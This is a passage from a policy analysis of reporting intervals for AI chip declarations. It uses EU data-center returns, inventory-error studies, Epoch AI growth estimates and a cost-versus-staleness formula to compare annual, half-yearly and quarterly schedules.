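Some of the first round's problems persisted in the second. According to the Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025), 104 of an estimated 184 to 289 Dutch data centers reported in the second round, 24 more than the year before. Of the sites that reported, 27 percent did not give their energy use, and these sites had 48 percent of the floor space. On average, they were about two and a half times as large as the sites that did. Judging completeness by the number of returns would therefore make the data look much more complete than they were. A chip register could mislead in the same way if a few of the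 largest holders left out their totals.

The Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) adds that concerns about confidentiality compromised the second round across the EU. According to the paper, the Dutch publication is more transparent than any other country's, so its visible gaps do not show that Dutch data were worse than those elsewhere. Holders might resist compute declarations less if they were confidential, but outsiders could not then find such gaps.

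### What the Commission decided to change

The Commission responded by proposing changes to the form and the checks but kept the annual interval. Its March 2026 draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), would have the database warn operators when an entry looked wrong. It would also remove the questions about data traffic, which had caused difficulties for parts of the industry and were not needed for the EU's planned efficiency labels. Colocation operators without complete server data would have to estimate what percentage of the floor area their figures covered, which would at least show readers that part of the total was missing.

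Operators' returns would still be due in May, but national authorities would have until August 15 to check them and tell the Commission that their country's reporting was complete. The draft doesn't require audits, though the Commission would have to consider partial certification or auditing when it reviewed the rules.

A revised draft of July 2026 changes some definitions again. According to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), operators would have to measure the energy use of IT equipment at each rack of servers instead of at the unit that distributes power to the racks. The law firm expects this to improve the reported efficiency ratios. If so, a data center could appear to become more efficient without changing anything.

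In July, Agence Europe's *Sustainability of data centres* quoted a Commission spokesperson who expected the draft to be adopted "in the coming weeks", but the member states and the European Parliament still had to examine it. The first labels are due by August 15, 2027, so it will take time to find out whether the automatic checks work.

The EU has tried only annual reporting, so these returns can't show whether half-yearly reporting would have been more or less accurate. They do show that leaving a year between reports did not prevent unclear definitions, missing records or an incomplete list of reporters. More frequent reporting would repeat those errors unless officials corrected them between rounds.

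### A monthly survey and a three-monthly summary

The US Energy Information Administration, the Department of Energy's statistical agency, tried a much shorter interval in early 2024. It began a mandatory survey that would have required commercial cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use every month for six months. Like AI compute holders, these miners run warehouses full of specialized chips, though not AI chips. The agency used an emergency procedure to skip the usual public comment period before starting the survey. A miner and an industry group sued, and within weeks the agency agreed to stop, destroy the data it had received and ask for comments before trying again. The dispute was mainly about the emergency procedure, so it doesn't show that miners couldn't produce monthly figures.

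California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires some AI developers to report every three months on risk rather than compute. The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing.

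Senate Bill 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California combines regular reports with faster event reports, much as the SEC does with Forms 10-Q and 8-K. But the regular reports are risk summaries, which are mostly judgment and contain no chip inventory, so they will be of little help in determining how often a holder can count its chips accurately.

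### Intervals in treaty drafts

Researchers who have drafted international agreements on AI have paid more attention to how inspectors could verify compliance than to how often compute holders should report. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, are unusual in suggesting a specific interval, tentatively 90 days.

Other proposals are less specific about frequency or rely on different methods. The arms control study of 2023 proposes only regular updates, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* relies mainly on continuous monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, based on security features in chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. If these worked, a treaty body would depend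 less on periodic declarations, but many of the technologies still need development and testing.

Scher and colleagues' draft sets its threshold at 16 H100s, so it would also cover far more holders than the Commerce Department's quarterly notices, which started at about 50,000 H100s. Even the EU's threshold is about 30 times higher than the draft's, and the EU received usable data from only 770 sites in its first round. A treaty body could begin with quarterly updates from the largest holders and add smaller ones once it had a reliable list of them.

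## How far does evidence from company accounts apply to counts of AI chips?

Counting chips requires no forecasts, so it avoids much of the uncertainty in a quarterly profit figure. But a compute holder still has to collect records from many sites by a deadline, under rules it may interpret in its own favor, and companies have long experience of doing this for their accounts. The comparison works better for a company reporting to its own government than for a government reporting to a treaty body.

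### How a holder would know its number

Purchase records are the obvious first source for a count of AI chips. For exported chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists invoices, shipping documents, carriers' tracking data and warehouse receiving reports. The records for one chip may be spread across several companies, because many buyers get their chips from server builders, or from small resellers that buy from a few large distributors. A holder's total purchases also include chips it has since sold or scrapped. American export filings have the same weakness, because they record cumulative shipments, not what a site holds now.

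An asset register lists what a company owns today. Accountants use it to spread the cost of equipment over the years of its use, so it may track money better than chips. A server can have a book value of zero and still run, and one line may cover a whole machine. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), a study of repairs at Google, reports that an H100 machine may contain eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip). A register is much more useful if it includes serial numbers, because the holder can then compare its list with the seller's and notice when two sites have listed the same chip.

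Software can list the machines that are switched on. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, for example, lists the GPUs at every site once the operator has installed a small program on each server. It can also check each day that a GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which excludes the H100. The service is optional and covers only servers with the program installed, so it would miss a cluster that the operator had forgotten.

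Staff can also test a register by walking along the racks and reading the serial numbers of a sample of chips. If 1 percent of the listed chips were missing, a random sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time, even in a very large fleet. But a sample drawn from the register can't reveal chips that nobody listed. To find those, staff would have to choose racks at random and look up their chips in the register.

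### Why the records disagree

Suppose that on June 30 a holder's chips are in the places below. The numbers are invented.

| Chips on June 30 | Number | In the purchase records? | On the software list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned and running | 90,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Owned, in transit | 4,000 | Yes | No |
| Owned, in storage or awaiting installation | 5,000 | Yes | No |
| Owned, under repair | 1,000 | Yes | No |
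| Leased from another company and running | 6,000 | No | Yes |

The total is 100,000 chips in the purchase records and 96,000 in the software. These totals are only 4 percent apart, although 16,000 chips appear on just one of the two lists. If the declaration had to cover every chip the holder owns or uses, the total would be 106,000. All three totals are correct counts of different things, so the rules have to specify which one to report.

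At a growing holder, delivery and installation probably cause the largest gap. Epoch AI, which estimates chip ownership mostly from chip companies' revenue, explains that these companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, sometimes a firm that assembles servers. Even after delivery, weeks or months can pass before the chips are running. The holder in the earlier example has 200,000 chips and adds 10,000 a month. If installation takes two months, it has 20,000 chips that it has received but not switched on. The method Avellar and Grunewald describe, which estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a message, works only once the chip is on a network.

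Repairs cause a smaller gap. Wen and colleagues write that a new machine at Google has to pass quality checks before it goes live. If monitoring later finds a problem, the machine goes offline for tests that take many hours. Each machine has more than 100 replaceable parts, and one faulty part stops the whole machine, so a bad cable can remove eight working GPUs from a list of running machines.

Failures often interrupt work in large fleets, but the chips are still in the building afterwards. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a recurring training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and hardware caused 78 percent of them. With 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day.

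For a count, the share of chips out of service at any one time matters more than the number of failures. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,056 GPUs in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its A100 servers were available 99.4 percent of the time and its H100 servers 99.3 percent. At those rates, a software list for 100,000 chips would omit 600 to 700 at any moment. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If each failure took two weeks to repair, 1,000 to 2,500 of 100,000 chips would be out of service at once.

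Permanent replacement is rarer: Avellar and Grunewald put it at about 0.45 percent a year for Delta, which would be 450 chips a year in a fleet of 100,000. Swapping a broken chip for a working one doesn't change the total if the broken one leaves the site, but the register has the wrong serial number until someone updates it.

Leasing and shared ownership complicate the count further, because a chip's owner and its user may be different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use from cloud companies, and outside investors own part of some data centers. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company, and in September 2026 it began publishing separate estimates of who uses the compute. The total would include a chip twice if both its owner and its user declared it, and omit it if each left the declaration to the other. Location is even harder to establish from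 outside. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI matched only 15 percent of frontier AI chips to the buildings that house them, though its search covered only large sites.

### Inventory records in shops

There seem to be no published error rates for chip registers, but researchers have checked other inventories. In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, DeHoratius and Raman (2008) examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65 percent were wrong. About a fifth of the records were off by six items or more.

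The retailer's total stock was not necessarily off by 65 percent, because a record counts as wrong even if it is off by one item, and errors in opposite directions cancel out in the total. If someone moves an eight-GPU server between two sites without recording the move, both sites' records are wrong but the total is right. That may be enough for someone who only wants the total, but an inspector visiting the first site would find eight chips missing.

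Chips should be easier to track than groceries. An H100 costs about $31,000 by Scher and colleagues' figures, and chips have serial numbers. A data center also has far fewer products than a shop, and customers don't take them through a checkout. The 65 percent figure is still a reason to doubt that a computerized register is accurate just because the system updates it automatically, but these differences mean it isn't a forecast for compute declarations.

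The causes of the errors are more useful for deciding how to check compute. Differences between product categories accounted for 26.4 percent of the variation in accuracy, and differences between stores for only 2.7 percent. If chip counts follow the same pattern, errors may be concentrated in certain kinds of equipment, such as spares and newly delivered servers, more than at badly run sites. Inspectors could then sample that equipment first. DeHoratius and Raman also found that inventory auditing practices reduced errors. This is a reason for chip holders to count more often, and they can do so without reporting more often.

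### Where the comparison is weak

Year-end corrections to warranties, taxes and bad debts have no equivalent in a list of chips. But a holder still has to decide whether to include chips still in crates and how to add up different models. Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents using their speed in 8-bit calculations, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. It uses 16-bit speed for chips that can't do 8-bit calculations. A different convention could give a different total for the same chips, but a convention can be settled in advance, unlike a forecast. Even so, simple quantities can be reported badly. Power and energy figures also involve little forecasting, yet many of those in the EU's data center returns were implausible.

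Companies also report their finances under common accounting standards. The SEC recognizes standards written by an independent body, which must be able to keep them up to date, according to *Financial Assurance* from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that compute has no generally accepted standard, and that record-keeping can differ even between divisions of a large company. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only one earlier public set of guidelines, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Both sets mainly cover how to measure the compute used in AI projects, which is a flow. Rules for counting a stock of chips could be much shorter, but someone would still have to write them and update them as new chips appeared.

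Listed companies already close their books each quarter, but private firms and state bodies may not. This is a minor problem for most chips, because Epoch AI finds that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and sometimes Oracle own most of the world's AI compute, and all five are listed. The rest belongs to holders such as smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects and national laboratories. Government-backed projects made up about 15 percent of NVIDIA's AI sales in 2025, though companies seem to own most of these projects. A quarterly close doesn't produce a chip count, but a listed company could extend the same routine and controls to chips, while some other holders would have to start from nothing.

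An error too small to matter in company accounts could matter a great deal in a declaration. Investors may not care if a company's inventory is off by 1 percent. For a holder with a million chips, 1 percent is 10,000 chips, and according to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites may fail to find a data center with fewer chips than that. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a small fraction of the world's AI compute could fall within the margin of error of the methods used to verify it. So the findings about companies may show what makes errors more or less common, but not how much error a treaty could allow.

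Investors can punish a company that doesn't report by selling its shares, but a treaty body has no equivalent penalty. Governments can get reports without market pressure. American banks, for example, file quarterly Call Reports because the law requires it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that US officials could pick an exported chip at random by its serial number, tell its owner to send it in within 24 to 48 hours, and investigate if it is late or missing. This could work for a government that can fine a company or refuse it more chips. A treaty body has only the powers its members give it, and a country that makes its own chips has less to fear from losing foreign supplies.

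Publicity is harder to replace. Analysts, journalists and competitors can read a 10-Q and question it, and the company is legally liable for false statements. Confidential declarations would not get this outside scrutiny, but companies could still be held liable for false ones. American export filings, for example, are not public, but officials can use them to enforce export rules.

Records from the other party to each chip sale could provide some of the checking that outside readers provide for company accounts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer of an advanced chip to a registry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that inspectors compare such a registry with factory output, customs documents and buyers' records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*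 (2026) describes a registry that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for nuclear material. Such checks would work best for new chips, because records for chips already in use may be incomplete and some of those chips have changed owners several times.

The most serious objection to applying this evidence is that a state may want to mislead. The evidence from companies mostly concerns honest mistakes and figures that managers have made to look a little better. A government hiding a military project would have stronger motives and could order its own officials to help. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that people can fake both documents and inspections. They also note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose early inspections concentrated on particular facilities, failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late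 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began using a much wider range of information about each country.

A shorter reporting interval would not have solved that problem or revealed a hidden data center. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden capacity the hardest part of enforcing an AI agreement. They argue that inspectors who could track every new chip from the factory would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. Accurate declarations would still help, because inspectors could spend less time on known sites and more on that search.

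### Which findings carry over

| Carries over | Finding about companies | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Well | They disclose less when the rules leave the content open | Holders with secrets have even more reason to disclose the minimum |
| Well | Sudden cuts in filing time can cause errors, mainly at smaller companies | Staff need time to reconcile records, whether of money or of chips |
| Well | An extra report costs less if the company already keeps the figures for itself | A holder with a reliable register can reuse it |
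| Partly | Much of the cost of each report may be fixed | Approval and checking cost something each time, but the dollar amounts are for full accounts |
| Partly | Some banks shrink their balance sheets around reporting dates | The motive is similar, but it is harder to move servers than to let a one-day loan end |
| Partly | Audited half-year reports go with fewer restatements | Checks may catch mistakes in a chip list, but not sites missing from it |
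| Hardly | Many costs need correcting at year-end | Only planned additions need a forecast |
| Hardly | Longer intervals widen bid-ask spreads and may raise the cost of equity | Nobody trades on a confidential declaration |
| Hardly | Some American companies invested less when they had to report more often | A confidential declaration can't move a share price |

The last two ratings assume that declarations are kept confidential. If governments published them, investors could react to a listed company's chip count, and the evidence about share prices and investment would become more relevant. The three findings that apply well to chip counts come from companies that were mostly trying to comply. They are a reasonable guide to how a cloud company would report to its own government, but they provide little evidence about how a government would report to a treaty body it had decided to deceive.

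## Which reporting interval would keep a compute declaration current and accurate?

The world's AI computing power now doubles about every nine months. A holder growing at that pace would have about 41 percent more computing power just before its next quarterly declaration arrived than its last one showed. A holder growing 5 percent a year would have less than 2 percent more. Nobody has tested these calculations on real declarations, but they suggest that no single interval suits both holders.

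### How fast the stock grows

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, which measures computing power in H100-equivalents. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and sales through the end of that year totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents. Growth seems to have slowed a little since. *AI chips* lists a November 2026 estimate that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, or doubled every 8.7 months.

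In October, Epoch AI published another estimate, which found that new capacity was doubling every nine months. It measures the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, not the total stock. But if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock ends up growing at the same rate, because older chips soon make up only a small part of it. Both estimates therefore imply a doubling time of about nine months, which the examples below use. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

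The number of chips grows more slowly than their combined computing power. In Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates, the total number of chips sold since 2022 rose 2.1-fold in the year to September 2025, while their combined computing power rose 3.3-fold. A declaration that gave only the number of chips would miss much of the growth in computing power. If it listed the chips by model, the recipient could work out both the number of chips and their computing power.

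### How far a declaration falls behind

The earlier staleness example assumed that a holder added the same number of chips every month. A holder that doubles at regular intervals adds more each time. If its stock doubles every *D* months and the latest declaration refers to a date *A* months ago, the stock is now 2^(*A*/*D*) times the declared figure. The declaration therefore understates the truth by

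1 − 2^(−*A*/*D*).

*A* is largest just before the next declaration arrives, when it equals the reporting interval plus the filing lag. For quarterly declarations with a 45-day lag, that is 4.5 months, or half of a nine-month doubling time. By then the stock has grown by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, so the declared figure is 71 percent of the true one.

| Reporting interval | Filing lag | Average gap, doubling every nine months | Largest gap, doubling every nine months | Largest gap, growing 5% a year |
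|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 15 days | 7% | 11% | 0.6% |
| Three months | 45 days | 20% | 29% | 1.8% |
| Six months | 45 days | 29% | 44% | 3.0% |
| One year | 90 days | 48% | 69% | 5.9% |

How fast a holder grows affects accuracy more here than how often it reports. The slow-growing holder's annual declaration would be more accurate, even just before it was replaced, than the fast-growing holder's monthly declaration would be on average.

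The results also depend on the doubling time, which is uncertain. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at seven months, which would make the largest gap for quarterly declarations 36 percent. An older Epoch AI estimate, which covers only NVIDIA's chips since 2019, implies a doubling time of ten months and a gap of 27 percent. A single company's computing power can grow much faster than the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's, most of it rented, has grown about fourfold a year. If an agreement required users as well as owners to declare, OpenAI's quarterly declarations would fall up to 41 percent behind.

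An agreement that limited new chips would slow all of this growth and so reduce most of the staleness. But chips could still leave a site without the change appearing in a declaration for as long as the interval plus the lag. That delay would be up to 4.5 months under quarterly reporting and 7.5 months under half-yearly reporting, even if the world's total stock had stopped growing.

### Growth in jumps

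A single site rarely follows a smooth curve. Epoch AI's estimates for a data center that Amazon built at New Carlisle, Indiana, and that Anthropic uses, look more like a staircase:

| Date | Estimated capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| May 10, 2025 | 0 |
| June 23, 2025 | 300,000 |
| October 17, 2025 | 300,000 |
| December 23, 2025 | 470,000 |
| March 23, 2026 | 690,000 |

Suppose Amazon had declared this site quarterly, with a 45-day lag. Its March 31 declaration would have given the capacity as zero and remained the latest until mid-August, seven weeks after the site reached 300,000. The June 30 declaration would then have been exactly right, and would still have been right in mid-October, three and a half months after the date it covered.

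Half-yearly declarations would have done as well as quarterly ones in 2025, because both jumps happened to come within about a week of June 30 or December 31. In 2026, a quarterly declaration would have shown the rise to 690,000 by mid-May, while a half-yearly one would not have shown it until mid-August.

A company with dozens of sites adds compute more smoothly in total than at any single site. But inspectors also need to know which buildings to visit, and the average gaps in the earlier table are a poor guide to individual buildings. A notice within days of a large delivery would help more with sudden increases at a single building than moving from quarterly to monthly declarations would.

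### When is a change larger than the counting error?

Frequent declarations are less useful if the differences between them are mostly counting errors. Suppose a holder has 100,000 H100-equivalents and its counts have random, independent errors, with about two counts in three falling within 2 percent of the truth.

The first count is then off by about 2,000. Three months later the stock has grown to 126,000, and the second count is off by about 2,520. The two errors sometimes cancel out, so the typical error of the difference is less than their sum:

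√(2,000² + 2,520²) ≈ 3,200.

The true change is 26,000, about eight times that error. The table shows the same calculation for other intervals and for the holder that grows 5 percent a year.

| Time between counts | Growth, doubling every nine months | Growth divided by its typical error | Growth at 5% a year | Growth divided by its typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.8% | 0.6 | 0.1% | 0.03 |
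| One month | 8% | 2.7 | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| Three months | 26% | 8 | 1.2% | 0.4 |
| Six months | 59% | 16 | 2.5% | 0.9 |
| One year | 152% | 28 | 5% | 1.7 |

If the fast-growing holder declared every week, about a quarter of its declarations would show a fall even though its stock was rising. About a third of the slow-growing holder's declarations would show a fall even if it declared only quarterly. Officials who investigated every fall would waste much of their time.

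Statisticians often treat a change as real only if it is at least twice its typical error. By that standard, the shortest useful interval is about three weeks for the fast-growing holder and 14 months for the slow-growing one. The 2 percent error is invented, and the answer is sensitive to it. With a 5 percent error, the fast-growing holder's monthly change would be barely larger than the error in that change, though its quarterly change would still be about three times the error.

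This test applies only to the difference between two successive declarations. A recipient who mainly wants to know the current total can still benefit from a more recent count. Growth exceeds a 2 percent counting error after about eight days for the fast-growing holder and about five months for the slow-growing holder. Weekly counts could also show the trend over a quarter, because averaging many counts reduces random errors.

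But real errors may not be random. If staff take every count from the same register, they will miss the same chips each time. Suppose they always forget a building with 5,000 H100-equivalents, so they report 95,000 at first and 121,000 three months later. Both totals are too low, but the change of 26,000 is correct. If they instead miss 5 percent of everything, they report 95,000 and then 119,700. The change is then 5 percent too small, but the growth rate is correct.

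A recipient who only compared a holder's successive declarations would therefore never notice these chips, however often the holder declared. The recipient would need an outside source, such as the sellers' records. When the holder found the forgotten building, its declared stock would jump by 5,000 chips without any purchase, so it should also correct its earlier declarations.

Changing which chips count as stock would distort a declaration more. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. Switching from counting delivered chips to counting running chips could therefore cut a declared total by 20 to 40 percent, about as much as a quarterly or half-yearly declaration falls behind. Faster installation also raises the number of running chips without any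 new purchases. At the cloud company CoreWeave, the time from delivery to earning revenue fell from about three months in May 2025 to weeks by the end of that year.

### Balancing the cost of reports against staleness

More frequent declarations cost more money, but the latest figure becomes less useful with each month that passes without a new one. A simple formula balances the two. If one declaration costs *c*, including the recipient's work in checking it, and the interval is *T* months, then declarations cost *c*/*T* a month.

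Assume that an out-of-date figure costs nothing on the reference date and that this cost rises steadily, by *k* dollars a month for every month that passes. Just before the next reference date it has reached *kT* a month, so its average is *kT*/2. The total monthly cost is

*c*/*T* + *kT*/2.

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where a small change in *T* makes no difference, that is, where its derivative, −*c*/*T*² + *k*/2, equals zero. Solving for *T* gives

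*T* = √(2*c*/*k*).

The production engineer Ford Harris derived the same square-root formula in 1913 to calculate how many of a part a factory should order at once. A filing lag would add the same amount of harm from staleness at every interval, so it wouldn't change which interval is best.

Suppose a declaration costs $90,000 and *k* is $20,000.

| Interval | Declarations, per month | Staleness, per month | Total, per month |
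|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $90,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Two months | $45,000 | $20,000 | $65,000 |
| Three months | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Six months | $15,000 | $60,000 | $75,000 |
| Twelve months | $7,500 | $120,000 | $127,500 |

A three-month interval has the lowest cost, but a two-month interval costs only 8 percent more. Doubling or halving the best interval always adds 25 percent to the cost. A drafter doesn't need to spend long deciding between three months and four, but choosing twelve months instead of three would more than double the cost.

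Because of the square root, the best interval changes proportionally less than the cost of a declaration or the harm from staleness. For the interval to halve, a declaration would have to cost a quarter as much, or staleness would have to do four times as much harm. A treaty body that wanted more frequent declarations could start by making them cheaper, though removing lines from a form may save little, as American banks found.

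The formula can't give a number of months because nobody knows *k*. Estimating *k* would require a monetary value for the mistakes a government might make because its figure was 100,000 chips too low, and those mistakes have no market price. The harm may not rise steadily either. An outdated figure might do no harm until a holder crosses a treaty limit, and a great deal afterwards.

Taken literally, the formula can give absurd results. Suppose three months is the right interval for a holder with 1 million H100-equivalents whose stock doubles every nine months. It adds about 80,000 in the next month. A holder with 1,000, growing 5 percent a year, adds about four. If harm is proportional to the number of chips missing from the latest declaration and each declaration costs the same, the small holder should report once every 35 years. The formula assumes that growth continues as expected, so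 it ignores the chance that the small holder will suddenly buy 50,000 chips or hide some. The formula still gives a reason to ask large, fast-growing holders to report more often than small, steady ones.

Engineers have studied more elaborate versions of this trade-off for sensors and phones that send data to a server. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Optimal Tradeoff Between Data Freshness and Update Cost in Information-update Systems*, minimized the sum of a penalty for stale data and an update cost, for example where an app pays people to collect data. *Age of Changed Information* (2021) treats old data as less harmful if nothing has changed, and proves for a special case that the best threshold for sending an update never falls as the update cost rises. These models support the direction of the square-root rule, but they don't supply a value of *k* for chips. They also don't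 account for concealment, which a company declaring its compute may have a reason to attempt.

### Four schedules for two holders

The table compares four schedules for the same two holders. The large holder has just declared 1 million H100-equivalents and doubles its compute every nine months, while the small one has declared 1,000 and grows 5 percent a year. In the first three schedules, staff physically count the chips before every declaration. In the fourth, they take a short total from the register each quarter, send it within 15 days, and physically count the chips once a year. Under this schedule they also send notices of large deliveries and transfers.

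| Schedule | Filing lag | Physical counts a year | Chips missing from the large holder's latest figure, at most | Chips missing from the small holder's latest figure, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 90 days | 1 | 2.2 million | 63 |
| Half-yearly | 45 days | 2 | 780,000 | 31 |
| Quarterly | 45 days | 4 | 410,000 | 18 |
| Quarterly totals, yearly count and notices | 15 days | 1 | 310,000, before any notices | 14, before any notices |

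The missing chips are in H100-equivalents and come only from growth. Counting errors would be extra.

**Annual.** A year is short enough for the small holder. The gap between its declared and actual stock would reach at most 63 H100-equivalents, or about eight servers of eight H100s each. A 2 percent counting error would be 20 H100-equivalents, so changes between quarterly declarations would mostly reflect counting errors. The holder should spend any money for better data on a more careful count, because more frequent counts would repeat the same mistakes. The fixed cost of each declaration is also most burdensome for small holders. For the large holder, an annual declaration would be nearly useless by the end of the year, when its actual stock would be more than three times the declared figure. A long interval also wouldn't guarantee accuracy, as the EU's data center returns showed.

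A half-yearly schedule gives inspectors time to correct one declaration before staff start counting for the next. With a 45-day lag, a quarterly declaration for March 31 arrives on May 15, which leaves 46 days until the next reference date. A half-yearly declaration for June 30 arrives on August 14 and leaves 139 days. If the first declarations contained as many errors as those EU returns did, inspectors would need that time to ask questions, visit sites and get the register corrected. Otherwise the next declaration might contain the same errors.

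The recipient could also estimate the growth since the last declaration. Suppose it assumes that the large holder's compute doubles every nine months, but it actually doubles every seven. After seven and a half months, the declared figure is 52 percent too low, but the recipient's estimate is only 15 percent too low. The recipient could improve the estimate by using the holder's planned additions. Outsiders can also watch the largest sites between declarations. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes public tracking of 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute.

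The case for half-yearly reporting would be even stronger if growth slowed. If the doubling time rose to 15 months (about 74 percent growth a year), half-yearly declarations would be as current as quarterly ones are today. The main weakness is that estimates work for steady growth but not for jumps or concealment. A holder that moved chips out on July 1 would not have to report a lower count until the following February.

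**Quarterly declarations** would reveal that removal three months sooner, in mid-November. They would also let the recipient compare the holder's planned and actual additions four times a year. For the large holder, a quarter's growth is about eight times the counting error, so the recipient is unlikely to mistake errors for growth. Most of the largest holders could count chips as part of their quarterly close.

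The drawback is that this requires four physical counts a year, with less time to correct each one. Staff might copy old figures for distant sites, as in the invented example at the start, and the extra declarations would then add little new information. The evidence on American filing deadlines also suggests introducing the 45-day lag gradually.

**Quarterly totals, a yearly count and notices**

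The large holder's figures go out of date much faster than its register is likely to become inaccurate. If staff failed to record the removal of 0.2 percent of the chips each month, the register would be off by about 2 percent after a year, whereas the stock grows by that much in eight days. It therefore makes sense to report totals from the register often and count the chips physically less often.

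Notices would then cover the jumps. If they promptly covered four-fifths of the large holder's growth, the largest gap would fall from 310,000 to about 62,000. No other schedule in the table with only one physical count a year comes close to that.

This schedule also depends most on good records and honest holders. The short total is easy to produce only if the register already combines figures from every site, and 15 days may be too little for a holder that has to collect them by email. A holder could hide chips by leaving them out of both its notices and its totals, though inspectors could make this riskier by choosing the date of the yearly count without warning. The extra quarterly paperwork would have almost no benefit for the small holder, which may go years without a large delivery.

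### Sorting holders by size or by growth

An agreement could require large holders to report more often than small ones. This looks efficient because ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest holders owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025.

But if the other holders grow just as fast, relaxing the rules for all of them would make the world total much less current. The calculation below weights the largest gaps from the earlier table by each group's share of the stock.

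| The five largest holders report | Everyone else reports | Largest gap in the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | Quarterly | 29% |
| Quarterly | Half-yearly | 34% |
| Quarterly | Annually | 41% |
| Half-yearly | Half-yearly | 44% |

If five companies reported quarterly and all other holders reported annually, the declared total would lag almost as much as if every holder reported twice a year. The smaller holders, which own 29 percent of the compute, would account for nearly half of that lag.

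Slow growth is therefore a better reason than small size for giving a holder a longer interval. A university whose cluster hasn't changed in two years could safely report once a year, but a new cloud company of the same size that was doubling every six months could not. The treaty body could set each holder's interval based on its past declarations and planned additions, and require any holder on the longer interval to report large purchases when they happen. If a purchase pushed the holder's growth above an agreed rate, it would move to the shorter interval from the next reference date.
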